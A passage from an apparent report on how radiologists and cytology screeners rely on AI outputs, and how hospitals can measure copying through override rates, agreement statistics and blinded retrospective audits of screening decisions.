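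The experiment measured perceived fault, not independence. Participants learned from the story in what order the radiologist had worked, then decided whether he had met his duty of care. They did not have to judge whether he had really formed his own opinion. He was also equally wrong in both versions of the story.

The order of the readings may not have caused the effect. The radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI result also read it twice, so participants may have been rewarding the extra effort. A third group, told about two readings that both came after the AI result, would have helped separate these explanations. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says that the study did not explore the reasons for the effect. The study also did not test what happens when both the radiologist and the AI miss the abnormality.

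In a real lawsuit, the radiologist would have to prove that he had read the scan before seeing the software's output, and a locked, time-stamped opinion would be good evidence. But the record could also hurt him. If he had entered "bleeding" and then changed it to "normal" because the software found nothing, the patient's lawyer could show the jury that he had been right at first. Radiologists may therefore have mixed feelings about keeping such a record.

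### The extra time and the case for concurrent display

Entering a first opinion takes time on every case. In the German study, the median reading time in the AI viewer was 30 seconds for examinations without a tag or alert and 16 seconds for those tagged as normal. If entering an opinion took five seconds, it would lengthen the first by a sixth and the second by almost a third. Hiding the "normal" tag might add more time than that, since some of the time saved on tagged examinations may come from the tag itself.

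A hospital can reduce the extra work by showing reviewers the output only when it conflicts with their first opinion. The German safety net worked this way and interrupted radiologists in fewer than 1% of the examinations in the AI group. In ScreenTrustCAD, disagreements went to a consensus discussion. Dembrower and colleagues, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging, calculated that replacing one of two radiologists with AI would save 100,000 readings per 100,000 women and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the discussions would take less than 8% of the time saved.

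Running the software on every case after the report is finished preserves the unaided opinion best, but it can produce many false alarms. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* applied AI to 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported, and the software disagreed with 5,289 of the reports. A radiologist supplied by the software company reviewed the disagreements and found 47 important misses. The hospitals confirmed 35 of these, or about one for every 150 disagreements reviewed. Patients may also have left or started treatment by the time anyone finds an error.

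One argument for concurrent display is that it saves reviewers the effort of recording an opinion first. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites a reader study in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Average reading time was about two and a half minutes with or without AI, differing by at most three seconds. In other experiments, radiologists have also detected cancer better with concurrent AI.

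Dependence on the output can also benefit patients. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may make radiologists who see the "normal" tag less likely to recall healthy women unnecessarily. In MASAI, where the risk score was visible throughout, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings. Screening managers whose main aim is to find cancers could reasonably prefer that result to having independent opinions on file.

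According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues argue that reading a case before seeing the machine output should in theory prevent anchoring and reduce automation bias. But a drawback of committing early is that reviewers can anchor on their own first opinion instead of the machine's. Tests with deliberately wrong outputs can separately measure how often reviewers abandon a correct first opinion.

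Some software saves little work unless the reviewer sees its output first. When a device selects 22 fields on a slide for a cytology screener, she would have to examine the whole slide to form an opinion without it, and the device is meant to save her that work. A draft report saves a radiologist little time if she has to write her own before seeing it.

The record is most useful when someone is entitled to the reviewer's own decision and may later dispute it. An insurance physician, for example, could be required to enter "approve" or "refuse", with a reason from the patient's file, before seeing the software's proposal. A patient who challenged a refusal could then examine that entry as well as the physician's signature. The extra minute this takes is easier to justify for an expensive treatment than for a routine blood test.

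A hospital that cannot collect first opinions on every case could require them on a random sample. This would show how its radiologists read without the machine output and how often they change their minds after seeing it. But a radiologist can tell when the output is missing and may take more care with those cases, so the sample could make her look more independent than she is on her other cases.

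## What rates of agreement and disagreement can show

Most hospitals do not record a reviewer's opinion before she sees the machine output, but they usually store both the output and her final conclusion. They can therefore count cases of discordance, in which the two differ. The reviewer's override rate is the share of outputs she rejects.

### How hospitals count disagreements

Some software, such as the German safety net alert, makes the reviewer press "accept" or "reject". Figures from Eisemann and colleagues on this alert show how much an override rate depends on the denominator. In the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious. The alert appeared in 2,233 of them, after a radiologist had called the images unsuspicious, and radiologists rejected it in 1,156. A hospital could accurately report its override rate as 52% of the alerts radiologists saw, 29% of the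 software's "highly suspicious" ratings, or 0.4% of all examinations in the group.

Examinations with an accepted alert still went to a consensus conference, and doctors recalled the woman in only 541 of these 1,077 examinations.

Where there is no button, an auditor can compare the output with the text of the report. The American College of Radiology (ACR) does this in Assess-AI, a registry announced in *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry* (2024). Hospitals submit their AI results with de-identified reports. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a large language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry compares the answer with the AI result and shows each hospital its rates of agreement and disagreement beside national figures.

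Language models misread some reports. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), researchers had nine language models read the conclusions of 29,766 head CT reports to check a tool that flags bleeding. The best two reached an area under the curve of only 0.78. Newer models may do better, but even a low error rate matters when real disagreements are rare. Suppose a radiologist and the software disagree on 3% of scans, and the language model misreads 2% of reports at random. The recorded disagreement rate will be about 4.9%, and two in five of those disagreements will be misreadings.

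The ACR built the registry to monitor software, not radiologists. According to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, its concordance reports cover one facility and one algorithm at a time, so a radiologist who copied every output would be averaged with the rest of her department. The ACR also treats the finding in the report as a "surrogate ground truth", a stand-in for the right answer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, also accepts the final report as a surrogate when a hospital monitors its software. This is risky if the radiologist saw the output first, because if every radiologist copied it, concordance would be 100% even for a poor product.

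A hospital can also ask someone to review the cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed and decide which was right. The review may reveal a misread report, a software error or a finding the radiologist overlooked. It will not reveal an error she copied from the software, because that case counts as an agreement.

### Lung-clot software at eight sites

The preprint *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The scans came from eight sites of an American health system, where 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites introduced detection software between 2019 and 2022, and 62,915 of the scans date from after its arrival.

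When the software found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the worklist and displayed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Otherwise it displayed a grey marker. The researchers compared the diagnoses in the radiologists' reports with the software's output.

| Share of scans read with the software | Software: clot | Software: no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: clot | 8.9% | 1.6% |
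| Radiologist: no clot | 1.7% | 87.8% |

The radiologists and the software agreed on 96.7% of scans. Much of this agreement arises because most patients have no clot. If each had flagged as many scans as before, but chosen them at random, they would still have agreed on about 81%.

Radiologists confirmed about 98% of the negative outputs but 84% of the positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive outputs in the first year after installation and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give several possible reasons for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the alerts were usually right, become less critical, or worried about liability for rejecting a correct alert. The supplier also improved the software's interface during the study. Each of these would lower the rejection rate, so the fall cannot show which of them caused it.

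Override rates for individual radiologists varied widely, and some radiologists still rejected half of the positive outputs after several years. By the fifth year the median radiologist rejected none. However, the median radiologist read only 5.4 scans a month, or about 65 a year, and the software would mark about seven of those as positive. A radiologist who rejected each of the seven with a probability of 12% would reject none of them in about two years out of five. A hospital that flagged every radiologist without an override would therefore flag many because they had seen few positive outputs.

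Two readers can also have the same override rate for different reasons. The software logged whether radiologists moved the cursor over the alert's picture before signing. The quarter of radiologists who did this least often (for 8% of alerts) and the quarter who did it most often (45%) both confirmed about 81% of positive outputs, while a group in between (26%) confirmed 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group mostly relied on their own reading, while the second inspected the software's evidence and found reasons to reject it. The log is not enough to confirm this, because a radiologist can study the whole scan without moving the cursor over the alert.

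Follow-up scans helped show whether the radiologist or the software had been right, but only in part. After radiologists had rejected a positive output, 26 patients (a number implied by the published percentages) had another scan within 30 days. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software both found a clot in eight of them, and neither did in 17. But more than 90% of patients in the groups where the radiologist and the software had disagreed had no second scan, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

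### How much agreement to expect without copying

To judge whether an agreement rate is suspiciously high, an auditor needs to know how often a reader who never copies would agree with the software. That rate is easy to calculate for a yes/no question under one assumption.

Let *a* be the probability that the machine is right and *h* the probability that the reader would be right alone. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, because there are only two possible answers. If their errors are independent once we know the true answer, then:

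agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

If a reviewer and a machine each answer yes-or-no cases correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

Now suppose the reader copies a share *r* of the outputs, chosen without regard to the case, and decides the rest alone. She always agrees on the copied cases, so:

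agreement = *r* + (1 − *r*)[*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)]

If she copies a quarter of the outputs, her agreement rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.865, or 86.5%.

A second reader never copies the machine but is more skilled than the first. If the machine is right 90% of the time, her agreement rate is 0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*), where *h* is her accuracy. This equals 86.5% if *h* is about 0.956. An auditor who knew only the overall agreement rates could not tell the two readers apart, but could see the difference by separating the machine's correct outputs from its wrong ones.

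| Per 10,000 cases | Copies 25% of outputs, 90% accurate alone | Never copies, 95.6% accurate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a correct output (9,000 cases) | 8,325 | 8,606 |
| Agrees with a wrong output (1,000 cases) | 325 | 44 |
| Total agreements | 8,650 | 8,650 |

The first reader copies 25% of the wrong outputs and makes the same mistake herself on a tenth of the remaining 75%, so she agrees with 32.5% of them in total. The second reader agrees with a wrong output only when she is wrong too, which happens about 4% of the time.

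An auditor could try to use the agreement rate to estimate the share of cases in which the reader copied the machine's output, but the estimate depends heavily on the reader's unaided accuracy. At 86.5% agreement, the estimate is 25% if her unaided accuracy is 90%, about 13% if it is 93%, and zero if it is 95.6%. Few hospitals know their readers' unaided accuracy that precisely.

Looking only at the machine's errors is more informative, but those errors are easiest to find when the reviewer disagreed with the machine. If a radiologist recalls a woman whom the software had cleared, a biopsy may show that the software was wrong. If the radiologist copies the software's "normal" tag, nobody orders a biopsy, and the error may emerge only when the woman returns with a tumour.

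### Shared errors on hard cases

The formula assumes that the reader is no more likely to be wrong on cases the machine gets wrong than on other cases. This is often false, because some cases, such as a faint tumour in dense tissue, are hard for both.

Suppose that 80% of cases are easy, and the reader and the machine are always right about them. Each is right on half of the hard cases, and their errors on those cases are independent. Each is still right 90% of the time overall. But they agree on every easy case and half of the hard ones, so their agreement rate is 90%, instead of the 82% expected if their errors were independent across all cases.

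The effect on wrong outputs is larger. All the machine's errors are now on hard cases, where the reader is also wrong half the time, so she agrees with 50% of the wrong outputs without copying any. The reader who copied a quarter of the outputs agreed with only 32.5% of the wrong ones.

If the share of cases that the reviewer and the machine both get wrong is *c* higher than independent errors would produce, the share they both get right is also *c* higher, because their overall accuracies have not changed. The agreement rate therefore rises by 2*c*. In this example, they are both wrong on 5% of cases instead of 1%, so agreement rises by 8 percentage points.

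A reviewer who has only the machine's information is especially likely to share its errors. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* warns that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer can use only the same data as the system. An insurance physician who can phone the treating doctor can catch mistakes that the file alone would not reveal.

To separate shared difficulty from copying, an auditor needs an unaided baseline on comparable cases, which usually has to come from tests with planted errors or withheld outputs. If *u* is the share of wrong outputs that readers agree with when they cannot see them, and *v* the share when they can, the copying model gives:

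share copied = (*v* − *u*) ÷ (1 − *u*)

In the NHS eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, the readers' median miss rate on cancers that the software had failed to mark was 29% when they read alone and 61% when they had the software. The formula gives (0.61 − 0.29) ÷ 0.71, or about 45%, so the readers behaved as if they had copied the output on nearly half of these cases. Without the 29% baseline, an auditor might have blamed the software for all of the 61%.

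The 45% is a summary of the change, not a count of copied cases. A radiologist who never deliberately copies can produce the same figure if a missing mark makes them slightly less watchful. The figure also applies only to cases like those in the experiment.

### Why screening readers agree on almost everything

Suppose two people each recall 5% of women at random, without looking at any images. They agree on 90.5% of the women, because they both recall 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% and both clear 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Their disagreement is obvious only among the women whom at least one of them recalls, since they agree on fewer than 3% of that group.

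Real readers do better than chance, but healthy women still account for most of the agreement. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography software with the original first readers on 115,973 NHS mammograms. Sensitivity was 54.1% for the software and 43.7% for the first readers, and specificity was 94.3% for the software and 95.2% for the readers. The sensitivities are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared after screening. The published detection rates imply that about 17 women in 1,000 had cancer, including these later cases.

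If errors are independent, we can apply the first formula separately to each group:

- women with cancer: 0.541 × 0.437 + 0.459 × 0.563 ≈ 49% agreement;
- women without cancer: 0.943 × 0.952 + 0.057 × 0.048 ≈ 90% agreement.

Overall agreement would be 89.3%. If a radiologist with the same accuracy read every healthy woman's images independently but copied the output for every woman with cancer, overall agreement would rise only to 90.2%. The rate would change by less than one percentage point even though she had not used her own judgement on any of the cases that screening is meant to find.

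Statisticians often correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The two people who recall at random score 0, and the lung-clot figures give about 0.82. Kappa is a fairer measure of agreement than the raw rate when disease is rare, but it has the same ambiguity, because it rises whether the reader becomes more accurate or copies the machine more.

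The German screening study includes a baseline for agreement with the "normal" tag. The software classified all the examinations, but radiologists in the control group could not see the result. In that group, 5.1% of the examinations classified as normal went to a consensus conference because a radiologist found something suspicious (5,454 of 107,164). In the AI group, the figure was 5.2% (8,032 of 154,891). The radiologists therefore disagreed with the tag about as often when it was hidden as when at least one of them could see it.

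Radiologists in the control group also reached 95% agreement, without the tag. An auditor who saw only the AI group might have thought that rate too high. The comparison does not prove that the tag had no influence. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and in most AI-group examinations only one of the two radiologists used it. The tag could also have changed which women went to the conference without changing how many.

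### Routine agreement as a warning sign

The ICO treats routine agreement as a reason to investigate. Its guidance on individual rights still includes the 2019 warning about reviewers who routinely agree with outputs without evidence that they assessed them. The ICO says that analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject outputs is a key part of risk monitoring. If the results fall outside an organisation's target levels, it suggests measures such as temporarily increasing human scrutiny.

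This guidance cites Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which Parliament has since reformed. The ICO regards the new wording in Article 22A as clarifying its earlier position on human involvement, so the warning probably still reflects the ICO's view.

The ICO does not say what percentage of agreement is too high, and choosing one would be hard. In the worked example, a reader who never copies agrees with the machine on 82% of cases if she is 90% accurate, while the German radiologists agreed with about 95% of "normal" tags they could not see. A limit of 95% would therefore suit neither task.

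The ICO also requires meaningful involvement in every decision if an organisation wants to treat a system as decision support, and an average agreement rate cannot establish that. If the manager in its recruitment case study overrules the software on 6 of 20 green candidates and none of 80 red ones, her overall agreement rate is 94%. An auditor who saw separate rates of 70% for green candidates and 100% for red ones would know to examine the red group more closely, though even a 100% rate would not prove that she ignored those candidates' answers.

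A high override rate does not prove good reviewing either. Brady and colleagues warn about under-reliance, in which radiologists distrust the software and disregard accurate results. A reviewer who habitually rejects outputs is also reacting to the machine instead of judging the case.

### Override targets and other incentives

If a manager worried about copying requires every reviewer to reject a minimum share of outputs, reviewers can meet that target without examining anything. A reader who reverses 13.5% of outputs at random and copies the rest agrees with the machine on 86.5% of cases, the same rate as the two readers in the table. If the machine is right 90% of the time, her accuracy is only 79%, compared with 90% for the partial copier and 95.6% for the reader who never copies.

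A more careful reviewer would choose token disagreements that do little harm, such as moving a suspicion score by one step or changing a minor phrase in a draft. These would meet the disagreement target, but the hospital would learn nothing from them about the serious cases. The minimum full-review rates for cytology screeners have a similar weakness. In breast screening, a target for rejecting "normal" tags could hurt patients directly, because a radiologist with too few overrides at the end of the month could meet it by recalling healthy women.

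Paperwork usually encourages agreement. If the software requires a written reason for rejecting an output but accepts agreement with one click, a tired reviewer has an incentive to agree. The override log that the ICO expects organisations to keep could have this effect. One remedy is to ask for a written reason on a random sample of agreements as well, so that agreeing does not always save time.

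Disagreeing with the machine can be the easier choice, as it was with the German alert. A radiologist who rejected the alert could finish with the case, while accepting it led to a consensus conference. Examinations with an alert already took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. A high rejection rate there could reflect independent judgement, poor alerts or a wish to avoid the conference.

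Fear of blame can also raise agreement. If a radiologist rejects an alert and the patient has a clot, the record shows that the software warned her. If she accepts a false alert, the patient may receive unnecessary treatment, but she can say that she followed an approved product. The ICO's guidance says that reviewers should feel confident that they will not suffer for overriding a system, and that policies and training cannot create this confidence without a supportive workplace culture.

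Hospitals can limit these problems by using override rates only to decide whose cases to review more closely. A sudden fall in one radiologist's rate is a good reason to examine recent cases where she agreed with the machine, especially if colleagues reading similar cases show no change. If the rate affects her pay or job, she has a reason to choose when to override based on how it will change her rate.

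### When following the machine is reasonable

Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, a radiologist is right 90% of the time, and she can't tell which of their disagreements she is right about. She will do best by following the software every time. This raises her accuracy to 95%, which benefits her patients, but her conclusions then depend entirely on the software's output.

The lung-clot radiologists may have had good reasons to reject fewer alerts. If they had seen that the alerts were usually right and rejected fewer for that reason, their trust was justified. But a radiologist who accepts a doubtful finding because the software has a good record might have signed a different report without the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues contrast this kind of learning with automation bias. The contrast matters a great deal for patient safety, but in both cases someone entitled to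 the radiologist's own opinion gets one that depends on the software.

A radiologist often has some idea of when she is likely to be right. She may know that the patient had surgery last month, or recognize an artefact that regularly causes errors in the software's output. She can then follow the output in most cases and reject it where she has better information. Her final accuracy may exceed the software's, even though most of her decisions are not independent.

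Following the software can be best for one radiologist and still make a screening programme worse. With the same accuracies and independent errors, she and the software would both be wrong on 0.5% of cases and would disagree on 14%. If a third reader settled the disagreements and was right on more than roughly 68% of them, the programme would make fewer errors than the software alone. If the radiologist follows the software on every case, there are no disagreements to settle, and the programme makes all of the software's errors, which affect 5% of cases.

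## Retrospective audit and blinded re-reading

In an audit, someone goes back to the images or slides and checks whether the signed conclusion was right. This might reveal an error that the reviewer copied from the software, which agreement rates cannot do. The strictest form is a blinded re-read, in which a later reader does not see the first reader's conclusion, the machine output, or the patient's outcome.

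### Choosing the cases

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a radiologist who reads screening mammograms with software. It could choose her cases at random, choose those where she and the software disagreed, or choose those of women who later turned out to have cancer.

Only a random sample of a reviewer's cases lets the hospital estimate her error rate across all her work, but nearly every case in it will be a healthy woman she correctly called normal. Cases where she disagreed with the machine contain more errors, but none that she copied from it. Re-reading the earlier scans of women later diagnosed with cancer finds the most missed tumours for the effort, including misses she copied, but the hospital may have to wait years for those diagnoses. This method also finds none of the healthy women she recalled unnecessarily.

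Studies of missed breast cancer often start from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that readers called normal. A hospital can also search its own reports for missed findings. In *Analysis of “visible in retrospect” to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports*, Noguchi, Yamashita and colleagues (2022) used the phrase “visible in retrospect” as a sign that an earlier reader had missed something. Such a search finds a miss only if a later radiologist noticed it and was willing to write it down.

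### Deciding what the auditor may see

An auditor is open to the same influences as the first reader. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe "satisfaction of report", in which a radiologist accepts an earlier report without reassessing the images independently. An auditor who reads the signed report first could do the same.

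Revealing information in stages reduces this risk. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists re-read negative examinations of 110 women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They first scored the images blinded. If all five gave both breasts the lowest score, the study classed the examination as truly negative without group discussion. That settled 53 cases. For the other 57, the radiologists looked at the diagnostic images and tissue findings and decided together whether the first readers had missed the cancer. Under this rule, an examination that none of the five had found suspicious could not be reclassified as an error in hindsight.

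An audit of AI-assisted reading should also at first withhold the machine output from the auditor. He could record an opinion from the images alone, then see the signed report, the output as the reader saw it, and finally the outcome, locking his opinion at each stage.

### Comparing and classifying the differences

If the auditor and the first reader disagree, the auditor may be wrong. A biopsy can sometimes settle the question, and otherwise a third reader can.

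The next step is to judge how serious the difference is. In *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, a reviewer used the RADPEER scale, on which 1 means agreement with the first reader, 2 an understandable miss and 3 a miss that should not have happened. For scores of 2 and 3, the reviewer looked for a cause, such as a technical limitation, the first reader's failure to see the abnormality, or a misjudgment of an abnormality the first reader did see.

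The images alone often cannot show whether a reader overlooked a tumour or saw it and dismissed it, but the reader's notes may help. The two radiologists who reviewed interval cancers for *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* could see the original readers' comments and annotations. They also checked whether the software had marked the cancer in the right place. A hospital could add that check to its own audits to learn which of a reader's errors repeated an error in the software's output.

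### The US cytology rules

US law requires Pap test laboratories to run several of these checks. Under the current regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition, a laboratory must rescreen slides from at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that its screeners called negative. It must choose the cases at random and include some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced screener must finish the rescreening before the laboratory reports the results of those cases.

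A second rule applies when a patient has a high-grade lesion or cancer. The laboratory must review all her normal or negative gynaecological specimens from the previous five years, if it still has them. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her physician and issue an amended report.

| Step | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
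| Rescreening at least 10% of negative cases | Abnormal cells that the first screener overlooked | Errors in the unselected cases, and cells that the rescreener also overlooks |
| Comparing high-grade and cancer reports with tissue results | Slides that the laboratory called more serious than the tissue showed | Disease on slides that it called negative |
| Five-year look-back | Earlier misses in women who now have serious disease | Misses in women whose disease nobody has found, or whom another laboratory diagnosed |
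| Comparing each screener's case reviews with the laboratory's overall figures | A screener whose results differ from her colleagues' | Errors that the whole laboratory shares |

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) guidance for laboratory inspectors, *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix C* (2024), adds that screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will rescreen, since they could otherwise take extra care with those slides. The guidance exempts one-person laboratories and those that employ only suitably qualified pathologists from the 10% rule, but these laboratories must still review some negative cases retrospectively.

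The regulation does not require a blinded rescreen. The sample consists of cases already called negative, so the rescreener knows the first result before she looks, unless the laboratory mixes in other slides.

In machine-assisted screening, a rescreener who looks only at the fields the device selected cannot catch what the first screener missed elsewhere on the slide. The regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for such devices but does not itself specify whether the rescreen must cover the whole slide.

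### Errors in the rescreen itself

*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* explains why rescreening leads laboratories to overstate their sensitivity. Most American laboratories that use rescreening report sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the sensitivity of routine Pap screening at around 80%. The figures differ because rescreeners miss most of what the first screeners missed. By one estimate, rescreening had a sensitivity of 30% when any atypical squamous cells counted as abnormal, and 0% for more serious categories.

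Suppose 1,000 slides are abnormal and the first screener reports 800 of them. Even if the laboratory rescreens every negative slide, a rescreener with 30% sensitivity finds only 60 of the 200 missed slides. The laboratory calculates a sensitivity of 800 ÷ 860, or 93%, when the true figure is 80%. If the rescreener finds none of the missed slides, the calculated figure is 100%.

Laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom have used prescreening to correct for this, with someone looking at each slide quickly before the full screen. Suppose this quick look catches 320 (40%) of the 800 abnormal slides that the full screener reports, and 80 that she misses. If it catches 40% of all her misses too, she missed 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200, and her sensitivity is 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%. However, the slides she missed are probably harder than average. If the quick look caught only 20% of those 200, it would find 40,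 and the laboratory would estimate 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 misses and a sensitivity of 89%.

*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that experts recommended a 60-second rescreen of every slide called negative or inadequate, rather than a normal-speed rescreen of 10%, because the rapid rescreen was as good at preventing false negatives. At least two Welsh laboratories added slides they knew were positive to see whether the rapid rescreen would catch them.

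Control cases can also reveal an auditor who is too ready to find fault. In *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, a Spanish study, reviewers re-read 61 negative smears from women who later had cervical cancer and 122 from women without cervical disease. They confirmed all 122 control smears as negative but found abnormalities in 16 of the 59 readable smears from the cancer patients (27%). If the reviewers did not know which group each smear came from, the control results are good evidence that they were not calling everything abnormal.

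### How hindsight changes the result

In an informed review of an interval cancer, the readers know that the woman developed cancer and can use later images to find where it was. This makes a faint shadow much easier to see when they look at the mammogram that the first reader called normal.

*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) measured the effect in Norway. Six radiologists reviewed mammograms of 231 interval cancers, along with 117 cancers that screening had detected and 373 normal cases. In *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (1999), McCann compared reviewing 59 interval cancers on their own to reviewing them mixed with 416 other examinations.

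| Review method | Share of interval cancers classed as missed |
|---|---|
| Norway, blinded, one reader | 19.9% |
| Norway, blinded, pairs | 23.4% |
| Norway, informed, one reader | 35.9% |
| Norway, informed, group consensus | 33.8% |
| Stockholm, mixed with other examinations | 12% to 15% |
| Stockholm, interval cancers only | 25% to 27% |

Single readers in Norway classed 83 cancers as missed with the informed method and 46 with the blinded method. Reviewers in Stockholm did not receive the later images that showed the cancers, but the share they classed as missed still almost doubled when they reviewed only interval cancers.

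The definition of a miss mattered even more. When the Norwegian researchers required at least four radiologists to score a case 2 or higher on a five-point scale of suspicion, 39 cancers counted as missed. Raising the minimum score to 4 reduced the count to three. An audit's share of missed cancers is therefore hard to interpret unless the audit also reports its review method and threshold.

Blinded figures can also be too high. Nearly half the cases in the Norwegian set had cancer, so readers may have been more suspicious than in ordinary screening. Hiding the test cases in routine work avoids this. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study that added old interval cancer mammograms to radiologists' daily reading without their knowledge. Readers who knew they were in a review called some of the cancers positive more often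 than readers who did not know.

An auditor should record the locations of findings as well as their labels. When reviewing interval cancers alone, readers from one Stockholm unit recalled almost as many women for the wrong area or the wrong breast as for the correct area.

The same radiologist may judge a case differently on review. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in an abstract for the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, compared nine readers' original decisions with their later opinions on the same interval cancers. In 53 of 85 instances, the reader who had originally called the mammogram normal now wanted to recall the woman. The study included only cancers that reviewers judged visible at screening, so it overstates how often readers generally change their minds. Still, the result fits Lehner and Yeo's warning that reviewers overstate how well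 they would have done alone.

An informed review is still useful for teaching, because it shows readers what early cancers look like. The Norwegian researchers recommend using both informed and blinded review. The blinded result is a fairer basis for judging whether a particular radiologist made an avoidable error.

### A national look-back in Poland

*Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes an audit of Poland's cervical screening programme. The auditors identified 613 possible false negatives among about 3.06 million Pap smears from 2010 to 2013, or 2.1 for every 10,000 negative results. Laboratories had called these smears negative, but the women were later diagnosed with cervical cancer. The auditors mixed the 613 slides with 1,226 randomly selected others, so that the three expert pathologists who assessed them could not assume that every slide came from a cancer patient.

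The audit took place between 2018 and 2021. Some laboratories refused or were unable to provide slides, so slides were available for only 431 of the 613 possible false negatives. After further exclusions, partly because different experts had assessed an earlier batch, the analysis covered 374 cases, or 61% of the 613.

The auditors compared the slides they had with the missing ones and found that the two groups differed significantly only in how often the original report mentioned an infection. They concluded that their results should apply to all 613. The comparison is reassuring, but it relied on recorded information because no expert could examine the missing slides. If a laboratory had withheld a slide because its abnormal cells were obvious, the comparison might not have revealed it. An auditor who can obtain the slides or images without the laboratory's cooperation avoids this problem.

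### Why an audit measures accuracy

An audit compares the reviewer's conclusion with the best available answer, so it passes a correct conclusion she copied from the machine output and fails a mistake she made independently.

In the German screening study, only about 1 in 5,800 examinations that the software classed as normal led to a confirmed cancer. Suppose a radiologist copied every "normal" tag and an auditor re-read a random sample of 500 of those examinations. The sample would have a more than 90% chance of containing no such cancer for the auditor to find.

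An auditor who sees the same machine output is even less likely to catch a copied error. In the NHS eye-tracking experiment, readers missed far more of the cancers the software had left unmarked if they could see its output. If auditors respond similarly, showing them the output would nearly halve their chance of finding such cancers. When an auditor also misses the cancer, the file contains a reassuring audit result even though two people have approved the software's mistake.

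Hiding the machine output makes the auditor's opinion independent of it, but does not show what the radiologist would have concluded without it. If the auditor finds a tumour that she missed, this shows that someone could find it without the software, but not that she would have. Without a record of how she performs unaided, he also cannot tell whether she copied an error from the machine or would have made it anyway.

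### Auditing one reader when errors are rare

An audit of a single reader may find too few errors to judge even her accuracy. McDonald, Caines and colleagues reported 3.34 missed cancers per 10,000 screening examinations among women aged 50 to 69 in Nova Scotia. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would miss about 1.7 cancers a year.

If the auditor re-reads a random 500 of her cases and would catch any miss among them, he has about a 15% chance of finding at least one. For a colleague who misses twice as many cancers, the chance is about 28%. The audit will most likely find nothing for either radiologist.

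An audit that finds no errors also can't rule out a substantial error rate. If the audit covers *n* random cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 500 cases, that is 60 per 10,000, or 18 times the Nova Scotia rate.

Starting from interval cancers is far more efficient. At the Nova Scotia rates, the radiologist would have about seven a year, including her 1.7 misses. But chance would still make it hard to distinguish her from the colleague who misses twice as many. She would have three or more misses in nearly a quarter of years, while the colleague would have two or fewer in about a third. Combining several years would separate them better, though the hospital may have changed its software during that time.

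### Keeping the display and the software version

An auditor who finds an error needs to know what was on the reviewer's screen. Rerunning the software on the old images may not recreate it, because a newer version can produce different marks and scores. Research papers often name the version. Conti and colleagues, for example, note that the MASAI trial used Transpara 1.7.0. A hospital needs the same information for every case, since an update can take effect during an audit period.

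The record of a machine output needs to include the time of the analysis as well as the software version. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammogram that a radiologist called normal on a busy day. A later analysis with Lunit INSIGHT MMG v1.1.7.1 marked a suspicious area and gave it a 38% likelihood of malignancy, and a biopsy found invasive cancer. If the hospital had stored that mark without the time of the analysis, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the radiologist had seen the mark and ignored it.

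To reconstruct a reading, a hospital would need to keep:

- the software version and its settings, including the score at which a mark appears;
- the complete output, with scores and locations;
- what the viewer and the worklist displayed, including any marks the reader had switched off;
- when each part of the output appeared, and when the reader recorded her conclusion.

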